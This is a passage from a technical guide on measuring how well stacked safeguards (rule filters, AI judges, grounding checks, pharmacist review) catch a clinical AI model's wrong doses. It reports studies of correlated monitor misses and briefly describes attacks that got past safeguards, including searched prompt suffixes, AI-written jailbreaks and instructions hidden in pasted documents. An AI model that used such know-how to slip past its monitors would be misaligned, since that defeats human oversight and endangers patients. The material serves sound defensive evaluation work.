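Yang tried to show independence using a standard fixed in advance. A miss by the judge should change the odds that the rules also miss the action by no more than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs met this standard. For three, the data were too sparse for any result to meet it. For the rules paired with GPT-5.5, the plausible range ran from about a third of the original odds to ten times the original odds.

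All four pairs met a looser standard, a correlation below 0.30. Yang discarded that standard because a pair of judges whose misses were plainly related also met it. The study concludes that it detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, which is weaker than finding that there is none.

Results on another team's test set of risky code support this caution. Every layer missed more than half of the 558 pieces the study could analyse. The misses of the rules and the judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in the study tried to get past the checks, so its joint miss rates do not apply to an attacker who looks for commands that defeat both layers.

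Yang also could not determine why the judges fail together. The study scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. This difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap in the judges' failures, depending on which layers the score used and how it counted escalations. The rest could come from similar training or from difficulty that the score did not capture. The cause makes little difference to the detection rating, since the wrong doses get through either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a different model could help if the problem is similar training, but not if the cases are hard for every model.

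### Judges from different vendors

Getting the second check from another company does not necessarily solve the problem of similar training. Yang tested this with a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 431 dangerous actions. Its misses correlated with those of all four other judges about as strongly as theirs did with each other. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 come from different companies in different countries, but together they counted as only 1.26 independent layers, compared with 1.83 for DeepSeek's model and the rules.

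GPT-5.5 at first seemed to pair better with the Claude judges than they did with one another. About half of that advantage disappeared when its frequent escalations were counted as misses. The rest may not be real either, because the operator had collected its verdicts under different conditions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that Yang cites, found that when models from different vendors both get a case wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer. Another 2025 paper, by Goel and colleagues, found that models with more errors in common are worse at overseeing each other. This matters if the clinic uses one company's model to write answers and another's to check them. Using a different vendor for the check is weak evidence that it will catch the assistant's errors, so a team should not lower D on that basis.

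### Separate tests against the whole stack

In an August 2026 paper, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two older open language models. They measured how often a harmful request produced a harmful answer with each safeguard alone and with all seven together. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, stopped nearly everything. The comparison is more informative without it, so the table gives the results for the other six on the main model.

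| Configuration | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| The best of the six by itself | 65% |
| Requests that got past all six in separate tests | 47% |
| All six together | 57% |

Multiplying the six separate rates gives about 14%. This is far too low, largely because each rate includes requests that the model itself refuses. Multiplying counts those refusals six times, which is the same mistake as crediting refusal training in both the occurrence and the detection rating.

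The 47% estimate avoids this error because it is based on the individual requests that got through in all of the separate tests. It was still ten percentage points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates were also too low for all four pairs of safeguards they tested, by about seven to nine points, and for the six-safeguard stack on the second model, where 6.3% of requests succeeded against an estimate of 1.3%.

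Part of the reason is probably chance. Results varied when the researchers repeated a test, and a request that happens to fail in one of six tests drops out of the overlap even if it would usually succeed. Some safeguards also change the text the model receives, so a later check gets different input than it did in its own test. The researchers chose the test inputs separately for each safeguard, so the tests do not show how two safeguards would handle the same input.

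The complete stack also raised more false alarms. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests drew a refusal from at least one of them. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

A correlation between two safeguards has to be compared with a baseline before it can be attributed to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their test repeatedly on the main model with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded each time. The correlation between runs was 0.62. Correlations between pairs of the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so none stood out clearly from the correlation that the requests and the test produced without safeguards. Some requests are easier to get an answer to than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation on the main model and 34% on the second.

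Two safeguards can appear perfectly correlated because neither blocks anything. When the researchers ran every safeguard on the same 800 inputs, two blocked none, so their results were identical to each other and to those of the unprotected model. A clinic would get the same result if it tested two abusive-language filters on answers that give wrong doses. Before interpreting an overlap, the team should check that each safeguard blocks at least some of the failures in question.

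### Whether a correlated check is worth having

Some correlated checks are a waste of money. None of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled let through fewer harmful requests than its stronger member did alone. The second safeguard in each pair added running costs and, in most cases, led to more refusals of harmless requests.

But correlation usually reduces the benefit of adding a safeguard without removing it. In the example with easy and hard doses, the second check still stops a third of the wrong doses that the first one misses. Yang's second judge halved the miss rate, but a third judge from the same vendor then stopped only three more actions out of 560. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the best safeguard let through 65%, and adding the other five lowered that only to 57%.

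Software engineers reached a similar position after the experiments of the 1980s. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of that research, reports clear evidence that running several different versions of a program makes a system more reliable than running one. It finds no agreement on how much more reliable, and concludes that the assumption that versions fail independently is untenable.

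The clinic therefore needs to know how much a particular check adds to the ones it already has. If its grounding check runs on a language model, a maximum-dose rule will probably add more than a second language model, because the rule doesn't read the answer the way a language model does. The rule has to come from a source other than the clinic's own guide, or both checks will miss an error in the guide. The rule also can't catch a dose that is too low, so a second language model would be the better choice for that line of the worksheet.

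## Crediting human review

The clinic's pharmacist is the last check before a wrong dose reaches a nurse. This check is the hardest to rate because the pharmacist's miss rate depends on which answers arrive, how many are wrong, and how much the pharmacist trusts the earlier checks.

### How earlier checks change the reviewer's job

Like any later check, the pharmacist receives fewer wrong doses, and they are harder to spot than average. Suppose the assistant states 100 doses a day and one is wrong. Without other checks, the pharmacist receives a wrong dose every day. If a grounding check first blocks 75% of wrong doses, the pharmacist receives one every four days on average. If it blocks 95%, the pharmacist receives one every 20 days.

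People are bad at watching for rare events. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe control-room operators scanning for a reading that is out of range but has set off no alarm. Operators are most likely to notice it on their first scan. Fatigue and the expectation that all is well then quickly reduce detection to a low level, where it stays. According to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the drop typically comes about 30 minutes into continuous monitoring. By making errors rarer, a better grounding check could therefore make the pharmacist worse at catching those that remain, and testing the two separately would not reveal this.

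Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A green label reading "supported by the dosing guide" beside each draft encourages it. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says a second checker's errors are likely to depend on the operator's if the two know and trust each other and the checker does not fill in a form. A pharmacist who has seen the label prove right for months has much the same reason to trust it. The clinic can reduce the effect by hiding the label until the pharmacist has recorded a decision.

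### What studies of human checking measure

Human review removes many errors from machine-written medical text. *For the record*, a review of software that turns recorded consultations into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, the miss rate was roughly 12%, or about one flawed note in eight.

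The clinic should not use that 12% figure, because a speech recogniser's mistake is often a word that makes no sense in its sentence and so is easier to notice than a language model's wrong dose, which reads as smoothly as a right one. The same review cites simulation studies in which serious errors remained even under controlled conditions. Omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Grounding checks are also weak at finding omissions, so the pharmacist may add less protection on the worksheet row for missing allergy warnings than on the row for wrong doses.

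*A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested doctors who worked with an AI model instead of checking a transcript. General cardiologists assessed cases with and without help from AMIE, a medical model, and more specialised cardiologists graded their responses. The graders found errors in 13.1% of assisted responses and 24.3% of unassisted ones, and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

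That is a good argument for giving cardiologists the model, but it doesn't provide a miss rate. The 13.1% is a share of all responses, while a detection rating is based on the share of the model's errors that the doctors let through. If the doctors added no errors of their own, the 13.1% could come from a model that was wrong in 13.1% of cases and doctors who corrected nothing, or from a model that was wrong in 52.4% of cases and doctors who corrected three quarters of its errors. A team rating human review should look for studies in which the researchers knew which drafts were wrong and counted how many of them the reviewers approved.

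### The THERP formulas

Without such a count, nuclear engineers use a formula to correct for dependence. Swain and Guttmann's handbook describes the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), which starts with the probability that a person fails at a task considered on its own. If the preceding task failed, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence and raises the probability accordingly.

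Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write the five formulas as one:

conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the reviewer's miss rate when working alone, and a is the degree of dependence. The value of a runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the miss rate moves from k towards certain failure. The table applies the formulas to a pharmacist who alone misses 25% of wrong doses and to one who misses 1%. The last column combines the pharmacist who misses 25% with a grounding check that also misses 25%.

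| Level of dependence | a | Formula | Pharmacist who alone misses 25% | Pharmacist who alone misses 1% | Joint miss rate, 25% check and 25% pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 25% | 1% | 6.3% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 28.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 35.7% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) / 2 | 62.5% | 50.5% | 15.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

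The top row is the product rule. The bottom row gives the pharmacist no credit, leaving the grounding check's 25% miss rate, as the best-control rule would. The dependence levels in between matter most for a good reviewer. Low dependence barely changes the miss rate of a pharmacist who misses 25%, but it makes the rate six times as high for one who misses 1%.

Swain and Guttmann explain the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures and checks it by adding in the same direction shows high dependence. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, though a 3 that looks like an 8 may still cause the same mistake twice. Starting afresh the next day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. Dependence is complete if the taxpayer gives an accountant false but believable expenses,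 because the accountant's figures will be wrong too.

The pharmacist's dependence level also varies with the working method and the cause of the error. If the dosing guide is out of date and the pharmacist consults only the passage on the screen, dependence is complete. A pharmacist who compares the number in the answer with the number in the passage repeats the grounding check, so high dependence seems reasonable. One who works out the dose from the child's weight and a separate reference book could justify a low rating. When two levels seem plausible, Swain and Guttmann advise using the higher.

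### Judged levels, made for plant operators

Swain and Guttmann chose the values of a by judgment, not from measurements. They tried a scale with the middle levels at about 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped it because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look implausibly rare. They settled on about 5%, 15% and 50% as interim values because these gave believable answers. They wrote of their models in general that "we hope that others will verify our speculations".

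According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have now tried to estimate the value of *a* from records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

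Those estimates are very uncertain. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and for six of the eight pairs, both actions failed together in just one trial. Every pair listed had failed together at least once, which pushes the estimates up. The researchers also assumed a value for k instead of measuring it, and they call the analysis preliminary.

Analysts disagree about whether to assume dependence or independence at the start. THERP treats dependence between small steps as normal and requires the analyst to justify independence. SPAR-H, a later method, applies the same five dependence levels to larger groups of tasks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on SPAR-H treats these groups as probably independent unless the same misunderstanding of the situation affects them all. SPAR-H also has a rule for repeated checking, which assigns at least moderate dependence to a second checker and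 at least high dependence to a third, but the guidance limits this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder.

One analyst could therefore assign the pharmacist zero dependence for working in another room, while another assigns high dependence for reading the same passage as the grounding check. The joint miss rate would be 6.3% with the first rating and 15.6% with the second. Nuclear practice offers little support for either rating, because the handbook covers people working with valves, switches and displays, and here software performs the preceding task.

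Actual counts remove the need to choose a dependence level, and Swain and Guttmann say that analysts should use them instead of the formulas wherever they exist. Suppose the clinic collects 100 wrong doses that got past the grounding check, and the pharmacist, working as usual, approves 50 of them. The conditional miss rate is then 50%. If the pharmacist misses 25% of wrong doses as the only safeguard, a is one third, which is between moderate and high dependence.

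### How much the reviewer reads

A reviewer catches nothing in the answers that nobody reads. If the pharmacist reads a random share of them, called the coverage, the effective miss rate is:

effective miss rate = 1 − coverage × (1 − reviewer's miss rate)

If a pharmacist reviews 10% of outputs and misses 25% of the errors in them, the review's overall miss rate is 1 − 0.10 × 0.75, or 92.5%. Reading that sample perfectly would lower the miss rate by only 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the sample would lower it by 7.5. Adding the sampled review to a grounding check that misses 25% of errors lowers the joint miss rate only to about 23%, even with zero dependence between the two.

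The formula should use the share of wrong doses that the pharmacist reads, which equals the share of answers read only if the sample is random. A control described as "pharmacist reads every dose" may apply only in working hours. If 30% of wrong doses arise at night, when the software releases answers unread, and the pharmacist catches 75% of the wrong doses they read, the effective miss rate is 1 − 0.70 × 0.75, or 47.5%. Before describing a control as covering every dose, the team should ask what happens at weekends, during staff illness and when the queue is long.

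Full coverage takes time. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-written draft note. At that pace, 100 notes would take seven and a half hours. An answer about a single dose is much shorter than a note, but a pharmacist who has to look up each dose in a second source may not be much faster. If the clinic adds answers without adding pharmacists, either the coverage falls or the 25% rises.

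### Review after release

Some clinics let the nurse see the answer at once and have a pharmacist read the log later. An example from Swain and Guttmann illustrates the value and limits of a later check. Every Monday a technician disconnects a backup generator to test it, and one time in 100 forgets to reconnect it. An inspector checks right after the test but misses one in ten of these lapses, so the generator stays disconnected after one test in 1,000.

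If someone leaves the backup disconnected after the Monday inspection and there is no other check, it stays disconnected for the 168 hours until the next test. A second check on Friday, which misses 5% of these lapses, cuts the average to about 104 hours. The backup is then available more of the time, but the chance that someone leaves it disconnected after the Monday inspection is still one in 1,000.

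A pharmacist who approves answers before release is like the Monday inspector, and one who reads the log is like the Friday check. If a wrong dose goes into a child's chart, to be given four times a day for five days, a log review the next morning comes too late for the first doses but might still stop 16 of the 20. The review therefore gets no detection credit on the row for stating a wrong dose. The team can give the longer exposure its own row, with "wrong dose continues after the first day" as the failure mode, and credit the review there.

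### Escalation

Many filters can block an answer, let it through, or refer a doubtful case to a person. A referral has not yet stopped the answer, because the person may approve it. But vendors and teams often have an incentive to count referrals as catches, because this makes the filter look better.

Yang's October 2026 study of checks on AI agents shows how much this can matter. The judges could answer "review", meaning that a human should decide. GPT-5.5 did so on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the fixed rules did so on 3 and the other three judges on between 2 and 17. Yang scored every result twice, once with "review" as a catch and once as a miss. Five conclusions changed:

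| Result | "Review" counts as caught | "Review" counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, unremarkable |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, similar to the other pairs |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra dangerous actions stopped when it joined three other judges | 21 | 13 |
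| Independent layers that it and one other judge are worth | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, which is too strong for the last, where GPT-5.5's advantage over pairs of Claude judges only halved. All five went in the same direction, because counting referrals as catches had inflated the results of the judge that made the most referrals. Yang attributes this to the scoring rule and warns against reading it as a comparison of vendors.

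No human reviewed the referred actions in the study, so Yang could not determine which count was right. For a product with a reviewer, the answer lies in between:

miss rate = share passed outright + share referred × reviewer's miss rate on referred cases

GPT-5.5 let 8 of the 560 actions through outright. If a reviewer wrongly approved a quarter of the 47 referrals, about 12 more would get through, for a combined miss rate of roughly 3.5%. The reviewer's miss rate needs to be measured separately, because a referral is a warning that something may be wrong and could make a pharmacist more careful than usual. The THERP formulas leave out this effect because they can only raise the miss rate.

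A team can also credit the same review twice. Suppose the clinic tests its filter on 100 wrong doses. The filter blocks 52, refers 40 to the pharmacist and passes 8 straight to the nurse. The pharmacist approves 25% of the wrong doses referred.

| How the team counts | Calculation | Wrong doses that reach a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist sees only the referrals | 8 + 25% of 40 | 18 |
| Pharmacist reads everything the filter did not block | 25% of 48 | 12 |
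| Filter credited with the referrals, then multiplied by the pharmacist's miss rate | 25% of 8 | 2 |

The last row is wrong under either arrangement. Its 8% miss rate for the filter counts all 40 referrals as stopped, although only the pharmacist can stop them. Multiplying by 25% then credits the pharmacist a second time, for 8 answers that never reach the pharmacist in the first arrangement.

To avoid this, the team can list the filter's automatic block, with its miss rate of 48%, separately from "filter refers doubtful doses, pharmacist decides". The second control belongs in the human bands of the detection scale however good the filter is. The entry should also state what happens when nobody answers a referral. If the software releases the dose after ten minutes, every unanswered referral of a wrong dose is a miss. If it keeps withholding the dose, the referral acts as a block, and any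 correct doses it holds back belong on the row for false alarms.

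## Testing the whole stack and filling in the row

A clinic can measure how far its safeguards' misses overlap by running all of them on the same wrong answers and counting how many get past every one. In this invented example, the cause on the worksheet line is that the model makes up a dose for a medicine the dosing guides do not cover. The detection controls are an output filter with maximum doses from a national reference, a grounding check, and a pharmacist who must approve every dose.

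### Collecting answers that are really wrong

After refusal training, the model still gives a wrong dose for 10% of questions about such medicines. The team asks 10,000 of these questions, saves each answer before any check acts on it, and uses the 1,000 with a wrong dose for the detection test. The team uses the other 9,000 only as evidence for the occurrence rating (O).

Before testing, the team has to define "wrong dose" in a way that matches the severity in the row. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a radiotherapy clinic that calculated O and D from its own quality-control records. For inaccurate organ outlines on scans, both came to 10, compared with published values of 6 for O and 5 for D. The clinic had recorded every inaccuracy, including ones with no effect on the patient. A dose test would have the same problem if it counted 5 mg as an error when the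 exact answer was 4.98 mg. The checks would miss many of these errors, and the row would then combine a D based on harmless errors with a severity of 9.

Testers need to decide how to handle doubtful cases, because dropping them makes the test easier than the real work. Yang kept only the 193 of 224 cloud-computing cases on which a human annotator agreed with the original label, so the miss rates for that set apply to clear cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their automated grader gave no verdict on 118 of 2,646 answers from the combined safeguards. A second grader classified 88 of the 118 as harmful answers that had got through, and these would have been hidden if the undecided cases had been counted as catches.

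The test material must not reveal the correct verdict either. In Yang's data, 126 of the 560 dangerous actions came with a human-written description containing a telltale word, so the main test hid the descriptions from the AI judges. This made a large difference for one judge, which missed 7 of 87 dangerous cloud-computing actions without the descriptions and none with them. A clinic could make the same mistake by naming a file "tenfold overdose 14", if the grounding check receives the file name along with the answer.

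### Running every check on the same answers

The filter and the grounding check each process all 1,000 wrong answers, including those the other has blocked. A live product may skip the grounding check once the filter has blocked an answer, so its logs cannot show how many wrong answers both would block.

| | Grounding check stops it | Grounding check misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops it | 640 | 60 | 700 |
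| Filter misses it | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The filter misses 30% of wrong doses and the grounding check misses 16%. If their misses were unrelated, about 48 answers would get past both, but 100 do. Reading those 100 answers might show why. For example, the model may have given the guides' dose for a similarly named medicine, which passes the grounding check and is too low to trigger the filter.

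The checks should run in the test as they run in the product. Yang sent cases to the AI judges in batches of ten, then sent 100 of them again one at a time, and between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed. A clinic whose grounding check processes one answer per call should test it that way too, even if batches would cost less.

The pharmacist then reads the 100 wrong answers that passed both checks and approves 60 of them, so the joint miss rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

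In a separate trial, the pharmacist reads all 1,000 answers and misses 250. The pharmacist misses 190 (21%) of the 900 answers that at least one other check would have stopped, and 60 (60%) of the 100 that none would have stopped. This trial is expensive, and the team needs it only to compare the pharmacist with the other controls, not to calculate the joint miss rate.

The pharmacist's test is only realistic if the wrong answers arrive among correct ones, at roughly their normal frequency. If one answer in 50 were wrong, a test with 100 wrong answers would need a queue of 5,000, which would take about 83 hours to read at a minute each. The clinic could spread the planted answers over several months of ordinary work, as long as the software stops every one before it reaches a nurse.

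In a final run, the team sends the questions through the assembled product, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards can perform worse together than separate tests suggest. If this run lets through clearly more than 6%, the team should use the higher figure and look for the interaction between safeguards.

### How many wrong answers are enough

The 6% comes from a sample, so the team reports it with a 95% confidence interval, which is 4.6% to 7.7% by the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method. If the true rate were 7.7%, a test of 1,000 would produce 60 or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. If it were 4.6%, the test would produce 60 or more misses, also only 2.5% of the time.

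The size of the test is the number of wrong doses in it, however many answers the team examined to find them. The table shows the same 6% from tests of different sizes. It uses the Task Group 100 scale, which assigns each D rating a percentage of undetected failures, with each percentage taken as the upper limit for that rating.

| Wrong doses tested | Got past everything | 95% interval | D at the lower end | D at the upper end |
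|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.2% to 12.6% | 6 | 8 |
| 250 | 15 | 3.4% to 9.7% | 6 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 4.6% to 7.7% | 6 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 240 | 5.3% to 6.8% | 7 | 7 |

With 1,000 cases, the clinic still cannot rule out a D of 6. Ruling it out would take roughly 4,000 cases, which is probably not worth the money when the clinic can use the upper end of the range.

A stack can stop every case in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a stack that stops all 100 wrong doses in a test could still miss about 3% of wrong doses. One miss in the test raises this 95% upper limit to about 4.7/n.

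| Claimed D | Joint miss rate at most | Wrong doses needed if none gets through | Needed if one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 6 | 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 5 | 2% | 150 | 240 |
| 4 | 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These limits are one-sided. With no misses, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, so the team should record which it uses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the two-sided interval to harmful model outputs and notes that the lower end is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful ones. The lower end hardly matters for a D rating, because the upper end is the cautious figure.

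All of this assumes that the test cases are separate and that the team chose the sample size in advance. A thousand rewordings of 20 questions provide far less evidence than 1,000 separate questions. A team that checks the result after every 100 answers and stops as soon as it looks good enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run.

### Failures that the test does not contain

The joint miss rate covers only the kinds of wrong dose in the test set. It doesn't measure how likely the next answer is to contain a kind of error that nobody has seen yet and that has no line in the worksheet. The classic estimate of that probability, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose the clinic examines 5,000 ordinary answers from its logs and finds 14 kinds of dosing error, five of them only once. The estimate is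 5/5,000, so about one answer in 1,000 would contain a new kind of error.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to stop testing. After each test, its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen before. The limit holds at every step at once, so a developer can check it after every test and stop when it falls below a chosen value. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the limit was tighter than one based on the 1953 estimate, even a version of that one meant to be checked only once.

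The basic method needs inputs drawn at random from real use, so the 1,000 deliberately collected wrong doses would not work. Li and colleagues extend it to tests with a different mix of tasks and to cheap automated labels that are sometimes wrong. The team also has to decide when two failures count as the same kind. Li and colleagues suggest, among other options, counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it, which suits a worksheet well.

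### Unfamiliar and hostile questions

An average over the whole test set can hide a group of cases on which the stack is weak. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, the fixed rules and GPT-5.5 together missed 10 of 560 dangerous actions, or 1.8%. They missed none of the 129 in the set that the developers had used to tune the rules, but 7 of the 87 unfamiliar cloud-computing actions, or 8%. The clinic should report the joint miss rate separately for groups such as children's doses, newly approved medicines and questions in a second language. A group with a much worse rate should have its own row in the worksheet.

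Hostile questions need a separate test, because an attacker looks for the cases that every check misses. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of harmful requests when a program searched for effective combinations of fixed sentences to put before the request. It let through 19% when another AI model wrote and revised the attacks, using about a thirtieth of the search effort.

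Good results on ordinary harmful requests did not carry over to attack prompts either. One of their safeguards, which read the model's internal state, ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 93% of the time but blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from the attack programs.

Few nurses will attack a dosing assistant, but someone could hide instructions in a document that a nurse pastes into it. This is a different cause from the model making up a dose, so it gets its own O and D ratings. The team should measure D with attacks designed for the clinic's own stack.

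### False alarms from the whole stack

The same run should include correct answers. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, the grounding check 5% and the pharmacist 1%. The stack then withholds between 5% of correct answers, if the false alarms overlap as much as possible, and 8%, if they don't overlap at all. This range assumes that each check behaves the same in the stack as it does alone.

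Alotaibi and Ahmed show how wrong that can be. They ran 400 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse by mistake. When they tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one refused 90% of the prompts, and the assembled stack refused 398 of the 400. The unprotected model refused 16%, so the safeguards caused most of the refusals.

Several filters set to block 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions were much stricter on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. With one of these filters in place, 26 of 100 such prompts went unanswered, compared with 8 when there were no safeguards. The correct answers in the clinic's test should therefore include some that look wrong, such as a correct dose that is unusually high. The test result goes in the row for "withholds a correct answer".

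### When a model version changes

A supplier can change the model behind a check without the clinic knowing. Yang requested one Claude model for 112 batches of cases, and an older version answered 50 of them. For 36 of the 50, the only sign was a field in the response that named the model. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar set but only 32% of those in the set used for tuning.

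Logging the version on every call takes almost no effort. Without that record, the clinic cannot tell whether a test result still applies to the live product.

The same model version can behave differently in a new set-up. One Claude model wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in an early collection. In a later collection, which recorded the same version but used different instructions and smaller batches, it wrongly flagged 76. Its misses fell from 38 to 21 of 560, so a team that looked only at misses would have called the change an improvement.

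What needs retesting depends on which model has changed:

- If the grounding check's model or threshold changes, the team reruns the check on the 1,000 stored answers. The pharmacist then reads any wrong answers that newly get past both checks.
- If the assistant's own model changes, the stored answers no longer represent its errors. The team has to collect new ones, and O needs new evidence too.
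- If the pharmacist's screen, workload or instructions change, the team repeats the planted-answer test with answers that the pharmacist has not seen.

Fixed review dates are not enough for AI checks. German medical physicists recommend a three-year improvement cycle for risk management in radiotherapy, according to *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice*. An AI check could change many times in three years.

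### Equivalent layers and the beta factor

Yang's equivalent layers and the older beta factor each condense the test into one number. In the example, the typical miss rate of one layer is about 22.9% (the geometric mean of 30%, 16% and 25%), so the stack is worth this many independent layers:

ln(0.06) / ln(0.229) = 1.91

The clinic has three safeguards that together do the work of about 1.9. The interval from 4.6% to 7.7% becomes 1.74 to 2.09 layers.

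The lowest possible value is usually a little above 1. If the grounding check's 160 misses had all got past both the filter and the pharmacist, the joint miss rate would be 16% and the formula would give 1.24. Yang calls this lowest value the floor and recommends reporting it. The clinic's stack is about 38% of the way from complete overlap to independence ((1.91 − 1.24) / (3 − 1.24)). If no failure gets past the stack, the formula gives no single value and the team can report only a lower limit.

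The measure describes overlap between layers, so it can get worse even when the stack as a whole does not. Yang added rules for cloud services to the fixed rules and paired them with GPT-5.5 on the cloud-computing cases. The rules became more accurate and the pair still missed the same 7 of 87 actions, but the equivalent layers fell from 1.96 to 1.71. Two independent checks that each miss half of all failures score a perfect 2.0, although a quarter of the failures get past both.

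The beta factor comes from reliability engineering, where it describes how often a failure in one channel takes out the others as well. In its usual form, a share β of each check's misses has a common cause and the rest are independent. For two checks that each miss a share q:

joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Two of Yang's judges each missed 59 of 560 actions, and both missed the same 29, which gives a β of about 0.46. The joint miss rate is therefore at least 46% of a single judge's rate, however well the other judge does on the remaining cases.

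The formula is awkward when the checks have different miss rates, because the percentage of shared misses depends on which check's misses are the denominator. In the clinic's test, the filter misses 63% of what the grounding check misses, while the grounding check misses 33% of what the filter misses. Anyone reporting a single percentage has to specify which of these it is.

The team needs the 6% for the detection (D) rating, rather than either of the other two measures. Yang recommends using figures like those two to choose which checks to combine, then testing the assembled stack.

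### Four ratings for one set of safeguards

The team can get very different ratings from the clinic's figures, depending on how it combines them. The table again uses the Task Group 100 scale, with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 3.

| Method | Miss rate | D | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single control (grounding check) | 16% | 9 | High |
| Product of the three separate rates | 1.2% | 5 | Medium |
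| Measured joint miss rate | 6% | 7 | High |
| Product, with refusal training's 10% included again | 0.12% | 2 | Low |

The best-control figure is cautious, at more than twice the measured rate. The product is too low by a factor of five, which reduces the priority by one level. Including refusal training, even though O already reflects it, makes the priority Low and removes any obligation to act. A team that measures the stack can still make that last error by dividing the 60 escapes by all 10,000 questions, which gives 0.6%, a D of 4 and again a Low priority.

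The cut-offs matter as much as the method. If a team chose the nearest percentage on the Task Group scale instead of treating each as an upper limit, the measured 6% would round to 5%, for a D of 6 and a Medium priority. The product's 1.2% would round to 1%, for a D of 4 and a Low priority. The worksheet therefore has to state the rule for values that fall between two steps.

Medical physicists have converted percentages to D ratings before. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* estimated how much each kind of quality check would reduce the share of undetected failures. It assumed that a very effective check would miss 20% of the failures that would otherwise go undetected, a moderately effective one 50% and a somewhat effective one 80%, and then converted the result back to the Task Group scale.

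In the clinic, this method would start with the 10% of wrong doses that get past both automatic checks. If the group judged the pharmacist very effective, the joint miss rate would be 2%, giving a D of 5 and a Medium priority. But the pharmacist's measured miss rate on these doses is 60%, which falls between the group's bottom two categories. The conversion is sound, but the clinic should use measured rates in it.

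### The priority table on a changed scale

A clinic that rates D on the Task Group scale also has to review the action priority table, as Omnex advises. A simple check is to calculate how many failures reach the user in different cells.

This needs rates for O as well. On the Task Group's occurrence scale, a 1 means that the failure arises in 0.01% of cases, a 3 means 0.05% and a 5 means up to 0.2%. If the clinic applies that scale to answers, these three situations let through the same number of wrong doses:

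| O | Joint miss rate | D | Wrong doses reaching a nurse, per million answers | Action priority at S = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 | 25 | Low |
| 3 | 5% | 6 | 25 | Medium |
| 5 | 1.25% | 5 | 25 | High |

Some difference in priority is reasonable, because the priority table favours prevention. A clinic might still object to giving the same danger to patients three different priorities. It could set a limit on wrong doses per million answers and raise the priority of any cell that exceeds it. In the example, O is 3, so the model makes up about 500 doses per million answers, and 30 of them reach a nurse. At the upper end of the interval, 38 reach a nurse.

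### The completed row

With the best-control rule and the handbook's own scale, the row's rating depends on what the clinic accepts as a proven method. This clinic counts a check as proven only if it misses at most 5% of failures. None of its controls meets that limit, so the two automatic ones get a 7 and the pharmacist's check gets an 8.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | States a wrong medicine dose |
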